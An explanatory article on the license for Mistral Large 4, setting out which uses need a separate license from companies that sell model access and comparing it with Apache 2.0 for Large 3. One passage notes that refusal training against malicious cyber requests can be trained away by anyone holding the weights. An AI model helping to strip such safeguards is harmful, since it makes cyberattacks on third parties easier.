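# The Mistral Large 4 license and its condition for companies that sell access to models

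## Background: who runs a model and what its license controls

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from Mistral AI, a Paris company. On October 29, 2026, Mistral released the model as a file that anyone can download, along with a license. Most people and companies may use the file for free, change it, share it and make money with it. Companies in the business of selling access to AI models need a separate license from Mistral before they can use the file commercially.

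A developer might give a model to nearly everyone except companies that sell access to models. The reasons are easier to understand if you know what the model file contains, what the model costs to run, and what a license can forbid.

### Weights and tokens

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

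Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the model's license determines what they may do with those weights. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (Laurent, 2026) counted at least eight major vendors of such models in September 2026 and found that no two of their model families had identical terms.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A model writes one token at a time and runs a new calculation with its weights for each. Companies that sell access usually bill by the million tokens. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens that a customer sends to Mistral Large 4 and $2.10 per million that the model writes, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

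Mistral Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters (1.05 trillion in Mistral's documentation) but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, or 52 billion with the embeddings and the output layer, which turn tokens into numbers and back. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) describes how this works: most of the weights are in separate blocks called experts, and the model sends each token through four of 128 experts plus one that every token shares.

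### Three ways to use a large model

The simplest way to use the model is through the developer's own API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. A customer's program sends text to Mistral's machines, which run the model and return the answer, and Mistral bills for the tokens. The customer never holds the weights and needs no special hardware, but the text passes through Mistral's systems.

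A customer can also go to another host, meaning a company that runs models on its own or rented machines and sells access to them. The customer still uses an API and pays for tokens, but a different company sees the text and collects the money. When Mistral released the previous model, Mistral Large 3, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0* listed Amazon Bedrock, Azure Foundry, Modal and IBM WatsonX among the platforms that offered it immediately. Developers can also host each other's models. Mistral's model catalog lists GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, alongside its own.

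A customer can also download the weights and run the model itself. The usual reason, given by Dotson (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, is that a company can keep the model behind its own firewall and work on sensitive data without exposing it to outsiders. A customer that rents the machines still runs the model itself if it loads the weights and controls what happens to them, while the owner of the building supplies only hardware and power. The customer is also responsible for upkeep. Mistral plans to tighten the model's safeguards over the coming months, and Cornelißen points out that anyone running a private copy gets such updates only by installing a new version.

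For the first three weeks, Mistral's API was the only one of these routes open to the public. Mistral launched the model there as a preview on October 6, 2026, and promised the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) reported a target date of October 27 and a custom Mistral license, whose text was not yet available. Mistral released the weights and the license on October 29 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the weights contain three more weeks of training than the preview. Until the license came out, a host could try the model but had no public terms showing whether it could ever sell access to it.

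### Why hosts exist

The Mistral Large 4 file is free, but almost nobody can run it themselves, so users need hosts. The whole file has to fit into the memory of GPUs, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. Mistral's main release stores each parameter in one byte and takes up 1.06 terabytes, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026).

A model that uses only about a twentieth of its weights per token does less calculation, but it still needs enough memory for all of them. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains why in a guide to running GLM-5.3, which has the same kind of design. Each token can go to different experts, so every expert has to stay available.

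An NVIDIA H200, a common data-center GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is barely enough for the weights and leaves almost no space for the data that must be stored for each conversation in progress. The setup that Digital Matters found in the guide to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, therefore spreads the model over sixteen H200s. A single server with eight of the newer B300 GPUs can hold the whole model. Mistral also publishes a compressed version of 610 gigabytes, which Stanciuc reports can run on four B200 or B300 GPUs, though these are also data-center equipment.

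Renting a suitable server costs tens of thousands of dollars a month. Digital Matters, an ad-funded blog, calculates that a rented eight-GPU server would have to generate about 17,000 tokens per second, day and night, before it became cheaper than Mistral's API. That is about 44 billion tokens over a 30-day month, for which Mistral would charge roughly $92,000. Given the source, and because a cheaper lease would lower the break-even rate proportionally, the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

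It is still a very large amount for one customer. Cornelißen cites a measured speed of 161 tokens per second for the model through an API. Someone who streamed one answer at that speed nonstop for the whole month would owe Mistral less than $900 for the output. More than a hundred such people would have to share the rented server before it paid for itself, and real users don't generate output continuously.

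A host profits from this gap. Part of the saving comes from having many customers, who keep a server busier than one would. The rest comes from processing their requests together. To generate a token, a GPU has to fetch the weights it needs from memory, and with only one request it spends much of its time fetching. When many requests arrive together, the server can fetch a block of weights once and use it for several of them, so total output rises much faster than cost.

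There is a limit to how many requests can share the same hardware. NVIDIA tested GLM-5.3 on two linked workstations, each with one large GPU. According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, total output peaked at about 608 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests. With 32, it fell to 385, and the average request took seven and a half minutes. A host's servers can handle far more than this small installation, but they face the same kind of limit. Hosting is therefore a separate business, because it takes a lot of hardware, steady traffic and engineers who know how to balance the two.

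Mistral trained its model on 3,800 GPUs in its own data centers, and Franzen puts the initial run at roughly two months. Mistral has to recover the cost of training, and token sales are an obvious way to do so. A host that downloads the weights for free pays only for its servers and staff, so it can sell the same model for less than Mistral. Whether this happens depends on what the license allows.

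### What a license does

Copyright gives the maker of a protected work the sole right to copy and adapt it. Putting the work on a public website does not give that right away. A license is the owner's permission for others to do some of what copyright reserves for the owner, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission.

Anyone who runs a model copies its weights when downloading the file, storing it and loading it into GPU memory. Training the model further or compressing it produces an adapted version. If copyright covers the weights, a host needs permission even to load the model onto its servers. The host's customers send and receive text but never receive a copy of the weights, so a license on the weights binds the host directly and affects customers only by limiting what the host may sell them.

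The law has not settled whether copyright covers model weights, because copyright protects the expression of human authors and weights come from an automatic calculation. A license for weights may therefore also have to work as a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it, whereas copyright holds against everyone. This difference affects people who get the model from someone other than Mistral. For example, another company, Unsloth, offers a converted copy of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, called *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*. The page gives the name of Mistral's license, but someone who downloads the model there may never have dealt with Mistral. That person would still need Mistral's permission under copyright, but under contract law Mistral would first have to show that the person accepted its terms.

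### The MIT license and one more paragraph

Mistral based its license for Large 4 on the MIT license, named after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Programmers have used the MIT license for decades, and it is popular partly because it has fewer than 200 words. The MIT license has three parts.

The license begins by giving anyone who obtains a copy of the software permission, free of charge, to deal in it "without restriction". This includes permission to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell copies of the software, and to let others do the same. The grant applies regardless of who the person is, how much money they make or what they want the software for.

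The only condition in the text is that every copy, and every substantial portion of one, must include the copyright notice and the permission text.

The last part is the warranty disclaimer. The software comes "as is", and its developer accepts no liability for what happens when someone uses it. If a language model gives a bad answer and a company's product goes wrong as a result, the company cannot expect the developer to pay for the damage, to the extent that local law allows the disclaimer.

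The plain MIT license requires a notice only with copies of the model. A host that keeps the weights on its own servers and sends out only text gives nobody a copy, so it does not have to name the developer to its customers. It also owes the developer no fee or share of its revenue. A developer who uses this license therefore lets any cloud company sell the model in competition with the developer's own API.

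One extra paragraph can change that. The grant makes the whole permission "subject to the following conditions", and the original has only one condition, the duty to include the notice. Suppose a drafter adds another, requiring companies in a certain line of business to get a separate license first. Those companies would lose the permission, even if the grant kept the words "any person" and "without restriction" and still meant the same thing for most readers.

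The requirement to get a separate license also differs in kind from the notice duty. Any company can include the notice without asking the developer, and one that forgot can add it in an afternoon. But a separate license has to come from the developer, who can set a price, choose among applicants or turn everyone down.

The license for Mistral Large 4 is called the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. Cornelißen and Maier both describe it as a modified MIT license, and Cornelißen locates the modification in its second paragraph. That description is accurate about the source of the wording but is little help in determining what a company may do, because it would fit a license that added a credit requirement for very large products as well as one that excluded a whole industry. What a host may do depends on how the second paragraph defines the business it restricts.

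## What the Mistral Large 4 license says

The license is a short file stored next to the weights in Mistral's Hugging Face repository. Two articles follow its text closely. Cornelißen paraphrased it in German on October 30, 2026, the day after the release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 published *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* on November 2 and listed the license file among the article's sources.

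The two articles agree on the main points, so they are fairly reliable for ordinary cases. But both are translations, and the only phrase of the central definition that Cornelißen quotes in English is "meaningful control over the inputs". The articles therefore narrow the possibilities but don't settle cases that depend on exactly how the license uses a word such as "commercial" or "affiliate".

### The grant and the notice

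The license begins with a grant of rights. According to Cornelißen, the grant covers commercial and non-commercial use and includes the right to train the weights further and distribute the results.

日本時事新聞 counts two conditions on that permission: the MIT license's notice requirement and the hosting condition, which is the paragraph about companies that run a Model as a Service (MaaS) business.

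If the license has only two conditions, it omits several that other developers impose. A company with an ordinary product doesn't have to show Mistral's name to its users, and it owes Mistral nothing if its sales pass a certain level. There is also no list of forbidden uses like the one Meta attached to its Llama models.

That last gap matters more for this model than for most, because it is good at finding and reproducing security flaws. According to 日本時事新聞, Mistral concluded from how people used the preview that the model could make real attacks easier. To protect against this, Mistral trained the model to refuse malicious cyber requests, and reported that it refuses 96.6% of them on average. But Maier notes that anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The license permits further training for any purpose, so doing this would break neither condition, although using the result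 to attack someone would still be a crime.

Mistral also has a version with looser moderation for work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Only vetted firms such as Orange Cyberdefense can get it, under contract. The license doesn't cover this version because Mistral didn't include it in the open release.

### The hosting condition

Under the second paragraph, a company that runs a MaaS business, or has an affiliate that runs one, needs a separate license from Mistral for any commercial use of the model. According to 日本時事新聞, the company must get that license before the commercial use begins.

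Under the definition, a company provides Model as a Service when third parties reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have substantial control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. An endpoint is a server address that programs send requests to. Inputs are the text and images that a customer sends. "Parameters" here almost certainly means request settings, such as how much the model should reason before answering, and not the trillion numbers in the weights. 日本時事新聞 uses the Japanese word for settings. The mention of training data covers a service that many hosts sell alongside plain access, where the host trains a private version of the model on examples the customer uploads.

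This is a fair description of what a host sells, but it would also cover much else, so the license excludes two activities. A company isn't providing Model as a Service if it has built the model into specific features of its own product, or if it only forwards requests to a model that someone else runs.

Cornelißen notes that Mistral set no revenue threshold, whereas Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, asks for a separate agreement only from hosts with more than $20 million in group revenue. A two-person hosting startup therefore needs Mistral's permission, as a large cloud company does.

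### Does the condition depend on the company or on the use?

Maier writes that any company offering the model as a service needs a separate license. This is a good short summary, but it makes the requirement depend on whether the company offers this model. In the two closer paraphrases, the requirement depends on what business the company is in, and it covers all commercial uses by a company in that business.

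Under Maier's version, a cloud company that sells access to other models could use Mistral Large 4 if it only wanted the model to help its accountants. Under the closer paraphrases, it apparently couldn't, because it runs a MaaS business and doing a company's accounts is a commercial purpose.

I think the structure of the paragraph favors the closer paraphrases.

The rule covers "any" commercial use, and a drafter would have had no reason to write "any" if the aim were only to stop companies from hosting the model. The mention of affiliates would also be almost pointless if the rule restricted only hosting, since an affiliate that hosted the model would itself need a license.

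The exclusion for forwarding is further evidence that being a MaaS business restricts what a company may do elsewhere, because the exclusion would otherwise have no practical value. A company that only forwards requests never holds the weights, so it copies nothing and needs no permission from Mistral for that. But a forwarding service may also want to run Mistral Large 4 for its own programmers, and it can do so without a license because forwarding doesn't make it a MaaS business.

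Mistral may have written the condition this way because it can't see what happens inside a cloud company's data center. If a host could freely keep the weights for its own use, Mistral would have to show that customers' requests were reaching those weights to prove a violation. It is easier to show that a company sells access to models, because the company advertises it.

#### Internal use

Cornelißen also writes that internal use is free, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the condition doesn't apply to use purely inside a company. This seems at first to contradict the rule that a host needs a license for any commercial use.

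The two are consistent if the remarks are about companies that aren't hosts. When a bank runs the model for its own staff, no third party gets access, so the bank isn't providing Model as a Service and the condition doesn't apply. Cornelißen's "anyway" (*ohnehin*) suggests this kind of inference, because he describes the two exclusions as express and then adds internal use as something that was never in question. The example in 日本時事新聞 also supports this reading, since it contrasts a company that builds the model into its internal systems with a cloud company that rents it out. Neither article discusses a company that does both.

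On this reading, internal use is free for everyone except MaaS businesses and their affiliates, who need a license if the use is commercial. This is the better reading of the rule as both articles report it, but it isn't certain. Taken literally, the sentence in 日本時事新聞 would also exempt internal use by MaaS businesses, which would be correct if the license expressly exempts it.

#### Which model the business has to offer

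A second uncertainty could matter more to cloud companies. Cornelißen's definition refers to third parties who access "the model". If that means Mistral Large 4 alone, a company that hosts only other developers' models isn't running a MaaS business in the license's sense. The cloud company from the example could then use Mistral Large 4 for its accounts without asking. The condition would still cover both a company and its affiliates, but it would apply only to groups that already serve this model to outsiders.

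Cornelißen seems to read it more broadly, since he concludes that the condition affects every provider of model hosting. Translations can't settle the question, and Japanese has no articles to distinguish "the model" from "a model". A host's lawyer should first check whether the English file defines the service using the license's own term for Mistral Large 4 or refers to models in general.

### Affiliates

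The condition extends to affiliates, so a company that has never sold access to a model may still need a license. A retailer could need one if its parent company also owns a cloud business.

Neither article reports a definition of "affiliate", which would be useful because the two translations differ in technical meaning. Cornelißen writes *verbundenes Unternehmen*, which in German company law mostly refers to companies connected by majority ownership or control. 日本時事新聞 writes 関連会社, which in Japanese accounting usually means a company that another can influence significantly without controlling it, typically with at least 20% of the votes. Both writers may have just picked the everyday word. Taken technically, though, if a bank owned 30% of a hosting startup without controlling it, the two would be affiliates under the Japanese term but generally not under the German one.

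Many commercial contracts use control as the test and often set the threshold at half of the shares or votes. If Mistral's license has no definition, a court would have to supply one, and a company with a large minority stake in a host would be unwise to assume how the court would rule.

A change in ownership could also bring a company under the rule. A manufacturer might use the model freely for a year and then be bought by a group that includes a host. It would then have an affiliate in the MaaS business, and the two articles mention no grace period or exception for uses that began earlier. A buyer that checks a company's software licenses before an acquisition would therefore want to know whether the company runs Mistral Large 4.

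### Eight cases

The table applies the condition to eight uses. Apart from the cloud company, the users and their affiliates are assumed to have no MaaS business beyond the activity described. The deciding words are translations, except for the phrase in quotation marks.

| Use | Result | Words that decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank runs a coding assistant for its own staff | Free | Third parties: none has access |
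| A company sells software with a built-in summary button | Free | Built into specific features |
| A startup sells a fine-tuned version through an API | Licensed | API; control over inputs |
| A company sells a chat product in which users can ask anything | Unclear | "Meaningful control over the inputs", against specific features |
| A router forwards requests to a host | Free | Forwarding to a model that someone else runs |
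| A cloud company that hosts other models uses this one only for its support desk | Unclear, probably licensed | Any commercial use, against the remarks on internal use |
| A firm rents out bare GPUs, and customers load the weights | Free | API or hosted endpoint: the firm offers neither |
| A university runs a free endpoint for researchers | Free | Commercial use: there is none |

Cornelißen reaches the same results for an internal coding assistant, software with an AI feature and an API for customers. The other five results come from applying the rule. Small changes in the facts would change several of the eight results.

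Large banks often put their computers in a separate subsidiary that serves the whole group. The subsidiary then gives the group's other companies access to the model through an API, and those companies control what they send. Whether the license's condition covers this arrangement depends on whether a sister company is a third party. It probably isn't, since the license treats affiliates as one unit in defining who is a host, and it would be odd to treat them as separate a few lines later.

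Cornelißen considers the software company safe as long as its customers can't use the model freely. A button that summarizes the open document clearly meets that test. If the company later adds a box where customers can type any request, its product becomes more like the chat product.

Once the startup runs a MaaS business, it needs Mistral's permission for both its API and its other commercial uses, including a coding assistant for its own three programmers. It could avoid this by selling the fine-tuned weights as a file for customers to run themselves, because the license allows commercial distribution of modified versions and selling a file doesn't give anyone access to a hosted model. But customers would then need hardware that can run a model of this size, which rules most of them out.

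A router is a service that receives a request and picks a host to answer it. A router loses the exclusion if it also keeps its own copy of the model running for times when the other hosts are busy, because it then answers some requests itself. The exclusion doesn't cover the host that the router picks, which needs its own license.

When a firm rents out bare GPUs, its customers run the model themselves, so it is up to each customer to check its own position under the license. A bank can rent the machines and run the model, but a startup that rents them to sell an API needs a license. Many GPU firms also sell more convenient products. If the firm loads the model and gives the customer an address to send requests to, it is offering a hosted endpoint, even if it reserves the machine for that customer and bills by the hour.

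Both uncertainties about hosts affect the cloud company's support desk. If the definition covers hosting of any model, the company runs a MaaS business. Helping paying customers is a commercial purpose on any ordinary understanding, even if only staff see the model's answers. Creative Commons has faced the same question for years with its noncommercial licenses, which treat a use as commercial if it is primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. A support desk would be commercial by that test. The company would be free to use the model this way only if the definition is limited to Mistral Large 4 or if the license exempts internal use for hosts as well. Because the answer depends on how a few words are read, it would be sensible for the company to ask Mistral first.

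A university's free endpoint fits most of the definition, since outsiders reach the model and decide what to send. The university doesn't need the separate license, however, because a company or institution needs it only for commercial use. It would need the license if it charged companies for access. A sponsored endpoint is a harder case. If a company pays the running costs and gets priority in return, the university is at least close to selling a service.

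### "Meaningful control over the inputs"

The chat product is the hardest of the eight because it depends on the phrase Cornelißen singles out as vague, "meaningful control over the inputs". He asks at what point customers who can prompt very freely have such control, and reports that the license doesn't specify that point.

A summary button is a textbook example of a model built into a specific feature, even though the customer supplies nearly everything the model reads. When a customer opens a 200-page contract and presses the button, the software company adds only a line or two of instructions. The test for such a feature therefore can't be how much of the text the customer supplies.

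Another test is whether customers can control the model's technical settings, but a product can meet the definition even if they can't. The definition, as Cornelißen gives it, joins inputs, parameters and training data with "or", so control over the inputs is enough by itself. API customers can usually set the standing instructions that the model gets before each conversation and adjust settings such as the randomness of the answers, while someone typing into a chat window normally can't. The test would therefore exempt almost every chat product, which makes it attractive to people who build them.

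A better test is the range of tasks the customer can give the model. The summary button lets the customer choose only the material, because the software company has already chosen the task, while an API lets the customer choose both. This test fits the exclusion for specific features and the way both articles paraphrase the rule. 日本時事新聞 describes a service that lets third parties use the model freely, and Cornelißen's answer for software companies holds only as long as customers can't access the model freely.

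Under that test, a tax program with a chat window for questions about the user's return would not need a license. A general assistant that writes poems, plans holidays and debugs code probably would, since its users get nearly everything the model can do. A coding agent falls in between. Its users write whatever they like, and the work ranges from fixing a typo to designing a system, but all of it is programming.

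A company offering a general assistant could still argue that it falls outside the definition. The definition mentions an API or a hosted endpoint, which are ways for programs to reach a model, and a person typing into a web page is using neither in the usual technical sense. 日本時事新聞 gives the wording as "an API or the like", which is looser and weakens the argument. The web page also sends each message to an endpoint, although the company controls that step, not the user.

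Mistral's stated purpose is of only limited help in interpreting the license. In its release announcement, Mistral presented open weights as a way for developers, enterprises and institutions to own, customize and control their AI. A company that builds a chat product on its own copy of the model is doing that, but it is also offering the public a substitute for Mistral's assistant. Mistral could reasonably object to a competitor that paid nothing for the model.

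If a dispute reached court, the drafting might weaken Mistral's case, because courts in many countries interpret an unclear standard term against the party that wrote it. A startup can't plan its business around that possibility, so Cornelißen's advice to ask Mistral before building such a product is sound. However, Mistral has a financial interest in the answer because it would like to sell the license.

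### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

Nobody may modify the weights without permission, and the license grants that permission on the same two conditions as permission to use them. A host therefore can't avoid the hosting condition by training the model for an hour, or compressing it, and selling access to the result as a different model.

Unsloth makes compressed versions of Mistral Large 4, which take up less memory because they store each weight less precisely. It tags all these files with Mistral's license, as "mistral-ecosystem-open-weight". In its guide *Mistral Large 4: Run Locally* (2026), Unsloth reports that the smallest version is 223 gigabytes, about a fifth of the original's size, and keeps 91% of the original's accuracy in predicting the next token. A 378-gigabyte version keeps 95%.

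The tag shows that Unsloth understood its compressed files to remain under Mistral's terms. It doesn't prove what the license requires, because the uploader chooses the tag. Unsloth also thanks Mistral for "day zero access", so the two companies were in contact around the release.

Compression makes the condition more important because it lowers the cost of becoming a host. The guide lists a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory as one machine that can hold the smallest version. Someone could sell access to that version from home, though slowly and to few customers, and would need the same license from Mistral as a company with a data center.

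Getting the model through an intermediary doesn't give a host permission either. Suppose a consultancy fine-tunes the model and uploads it with a plain MIT label, leaving out Mistral's license text. The consultancy has broken the license's notice requirement, and it can't pass on a right to host the model because it never had that right. A host that trusted the label might have a complaint against the consultancy, but it would still lack Mistral's permission under copyright law.

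The position is less clear for a model trained on Mistral Large 4's answers. Developers often do this to teach a small model some of what a large one can do. The small model contains none of the original weights, so copyright in those weights, if it exists, wouldn't obviously extend to it. A license can restrict the use of answers by contract, but neither Cornelißen nor 日本時事新聞 mentions such a term in this one. If there is none, a company could probably host the small model without asking Mistral. Making the small model would still be a commercial use of Mistral Large 4, however, and an existing host might need a license for that step. Mistral plans to build small specialized models on Mistral Large 4, and as the owner it can release them on any terms.

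### Price, duration, termination and patents

Neither article gives a price for the separate license or mentions any requirement that Mistral grant one, so a host can't tell from the public terms whether selling the model would be profitable. Mistral may also offer different hosts different prices.

The articles don't mention duration, termination or patents either. The license may still cover them, since a short news article can leave out a clause. But a license based on the MIT text would probably omit them, because the MIT text has no terms on any of the three.

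The MIT license has no end date and no clause that lets the developer withdraw the permission. Users generally treat the permission as lasting, but the license doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", which some longer licenses include to remove doubt. In practice, a developer has little power over copies that people already have. Mistral could still sue a company it could identify, and a host that publishes its prices is easy to identify.

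Termination matters most to a company that breaks the hosting condition by mistake. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, for example, restores the rights of a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of being notified. The MIT text has no similar provision. A chat company that wrongly believed it was outside the definition would have had no permission for its commercial use from the start, and the MIT text doesn't specify whether closing the service would be enough to fix the violation or whether the company would also owe Mistral for its past use.

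The MIT license doesn't mention patents, which are separate from copyright and can cover a method, such as a way of running a model faster. Lawyers disagree about how far the license's permission to use and sell the software implies a patent license. A company that wants certainty would need an express promise from Mistral not to enforce its patents against users of the model.

In an article on November 9, eleven days after Mistral published the weights, Maier still reported the hosting condition. Hugging Face keeps a dated history of every file in a repository, so a later change to the license would be visible there. A company that depends on the current terms should save the license file with the weights, in case it has to show which version it accepted.

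## Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0

Mistral released Mistral Large 3, the direct predecessor of Large 4, on December 2, 2025, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets any company download the weights and sell access to the model without asking or paying Mistral. Less than eleven months later, Mistral withheld that permission for Large 4.

Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200 GPUs, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and published a base version and one trained further to follow instructions.

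Large 3 is also easier to host than Large 4. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 675 gigabytes, so a server with eight H200s can hold them with about 450 gigabytes left for conversations in progress. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the page that accompanies the weights, offers a compressed version for a single server of older H100 or A100 GPUs. A host could sell access to the model using one ordinary data-center server, without a contract.

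### The copyright grant

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains open-source programs, published version 2.0 of its license in January 2004. It wrote the license for software, but the terms apply fairly easily to model weights. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, an entry in a standard catalog of licenses, gives the full text.

Section 2 gives every recipient a copyright license to reproduce, adapt, publicly display and perform, sublicense and distribute the work. For a model, that covers running and fine-tuning. *Licence Profile*, a law-journal article about Apache 2.0, finds this wording far less ambiguous, at least under US law, than that of older licenses that only permit "redistribution and use".

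The grant is also "perpetual" and "irrevocable", two words that the MIT license lacks. They mean that the permission has no end date and that Mistral can't withdraw it. If Mistral shut down its own API for Large 3 and deleted the file from Hugging Face, anyone with a copy of the model could still run it, sell access to it and pass it on. Users do have to keep to the license's conditions, so a company that hands out copies without the license text is acting outside the permission.

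The grant applies regardless of the user's line of business, revenue or purpose. All eight uses in the table for Large 4 would be free with Large 3, including the startup's API and the chat product in which users can ask anything. Large 3 users also don't have to interpret the phrase "meaningful control over the inputs".

Apache 2.0 treats a corporate group as a single licensee, whereas under the Large 4 license a company can lose its permission because it belongs to a group. Apache 2.0 defines "You" as the company using the work together with every entity that controls it, that it controls or that is under common control with it. Control means the power to direct the entity's management, ownership of at least 50% of its shares, or beneficial ownership. A bank that puts its computers in a subsidiary therefore gets permission for the whole group at once.

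Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers model weights, but that also matters much less for Large 3 than for Large 4. If a court ruled that it doesn't, companies hosting Large 3 would lose nothing, because they would no longer need the permission Apache 2.0 gives them. The same ruling would leave Mistral with only contract law to enforce Large 4's hosting condition.

### Patents

FOSSA's *Open Source Licenses 101* points out that Apache 2.0 expressly grants patent rights, whereas the MIT license leaves the question open.

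The patent grant in section 3 is free of charge and covers using the work, selling it and passing it on. It includes only patents that a contributor's own work necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the release. If Mistral had a patent on the way Large 3 chooses experts for each token, the license would cover it, because nobody could run the model without that method. A patent on a faster way of sharing a server among many customers probably wouldn't be covered, since a host can run Large 3 without it. The grant also comes only from Mistral and anyone whose contributions Mistral included, so it doesn't protect against an unrelated company's patents.

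A company loses this patent license if it sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a patent. If one host sued another for running Large 3, the first host's patent license would end on the day it filed. A counterclaim in someone else's lawsuit would have the same effect. Because "You" includes the whole corporate group, a cloud company can't get around this by having a subsidiary sue.

The copyright license survives such a lawsuit, so the host could keep its copies and continue to serve the model unless Mistral had a relevant patent and chose to enforce it. A dispute about patents on some other product does not affect the host's rights under Apache 2.0.

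### Notices, changes and names

The duties in Apache 2.0 apply mainly to people who distribute copies. They must include the license text and mark any file they changed with a prominent notice saying so. When they distribute an adapted version in the form people would use to modify it, they must also keep the original copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that still apply. If the developer supplied a file named NOTICE, they must include its credits too.

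These duties are light, though slightly heavier than those under the MIT license, which doesn't require changes to be marked. Marking changes is a little awkward with weights, because a file of numbers has no obvious place for a notice that readers would see. A company that fine-tunes Large 3 would be sensible to put the notice both in the file's metadata and on the download page.

A host that distributes no copies has none of these duties, as under the MIT license. Mistral AI's *Model weights* says that Apache 2.0 permits use "without any constraints". That is nearly accurate for running a model, but it omits the conditions on distributing copies.

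Anyone who modifies the model may license their modifications, or the modified version as a whole, under different terms, as long as they still meet the original conditions. For example, a consultancy could fine-tune Large 3 for insurance work and sell the result under a closed license that forbids customers to share it.

Companies can also attach their own terms to a service that runs the unmodified model. NVIDIA did this with its trial endpoint, which lets programmers test models for free through an API. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025) places the service under NVIDIA's trial terms and use of the model under NVIDIA's own community license, with Apache 2.0 listed as additional information. Programmers who dislike those terms can get the same weights from Mistral under Apache 2.0 alone.

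Section 6 of Apache 2.0 gives no right to use the developer's trademarks, except as needed to describe where the work came from. A host may advertise that it runs Mistral Large 3, but the license does not let it use Mistral's logo to present itself as an official partner. Under section 9, a host may also sell support or a warranty on its own responsibility. Apache 2.0 does not require Mistral to supply anything beyond the files it chose to release, so Mistral could use the license without disclosing the training data.

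### The two licenses side by side

The Large 4 column in this table is based on Cornelißen's account of the license and on the reading of the hosting condition set out earlier. "Free" in that column applies to companies that neither run a MaaS business nor have an affiliate that does.

| Right | Mistral Large 3 (Apache 2.0) | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral's license) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Free | Free |
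| Sale inside a product | Free | Free if the model is built into specific features; unclear for open-ended chat |
| Fine-tuning | Free | Free |
| Redistribution | Free, with the license text, notices and a statement of changes | Free, with the notice; the hosting condition still applies to whoever receives the copy |
| Hosting for others | Free | Separate license needed if commercial |
| Patents | Express license, which ends for anyone who sues over the model | No patent terms reported; the MIT text has none |
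| Revocation | Irrevocable | No term reported; the MIT text doesn't contain the word "irrevocable" |

The hosting condition accounts for most of the differences, but the last two rows come from Mistral's choice of the MIT license as a starting point, so they also affect companies that never host a model for others. Unless the Large 4 license has patent and revocation terms that neither account mentions, a bank that moves its coding assistant from Large 3 to Large 4 gives up an express patent license and an express promise that the permission will last. In return, it has one less notice to write if it shares a modified copy. A careful legal department would notice these changes, but few banks would choose a model because of them.

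### What hosts did with Large 3

Mistral AI listed ten places where customers could get its new models on launch day: its own Mistral AI Studio, Amazon Bedrock, Azure Foundry, Hugging Face, Modal, IBM WatsonX, OpenRouter, Fireworks, Unsloth AI and Together AI. NVIDIA NIM and Amazon SageMaker were to follow.

Fewer outside hosts sold access to Large 3 than this list suggests. Hugging Face is mainly a place to download files, Unsloth makes converted versions, Modal rents out GPUs on which customers run their own programs, and OpenRouter forwards requests to other companies. The list also covers the whole Mistral 3 family, which includes three much smaller models called Ministral 3. In April 2026, Together AI's catalog page for Mistral models, *Mistral AI*, showed all three Ministral models but not Large 3.

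Later counts are lower still, and they differ because each covers a different set of sellers. LLM Reference's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct* listed four providers in May 2026: Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Mistral. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* was tracking three of these, but not NVIDIA. OpenRouter's *Mistral Large 3 2512* listed only Mistral in early December, but OpenRouter counts only the companies it forwards requests to.

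These counts exclude two hosts that offer the model on dedicated machines, where each customer gets its own GPUs. One is Fireworks, as Fireworks AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* shows. The other is Baseten, which runs the model on B200 GPUs for business customers and wasn't on Mistral's launch list. Counting them, about half a dozen companies, including Mistral, have offered Large 3 as a hosted model. At least two of Mistral's competitors were still selling it through a shared API in late 2026.

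#### Prices

Mistral launched Large 3 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, and OpenRouter still listed those prices a year later. A host that got the weights for free could have charged less, but the large clouds apparently didn't. LLM Reference lists the same prices for Amazon, and CloudPrice's *Mistral Large 3* lists them for Microsoft. Both sites collect prices from elsewhere, so a customer should check the current price with the seller.

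For some work Mistral was the cheapest. It halves the price for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and don't need back immediately, and it charges $0.05 per million input tokens that the model has recently processed. LLM Reference found neither discount at Amazon. A customer with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would pay $0.80 at either company's standard rate but $0.40 for a batch job at Mistral. The only higher price in these listings is also Mistral's, a 10% surcharge for OpenRouter customers who want their requests to stay in Europe.

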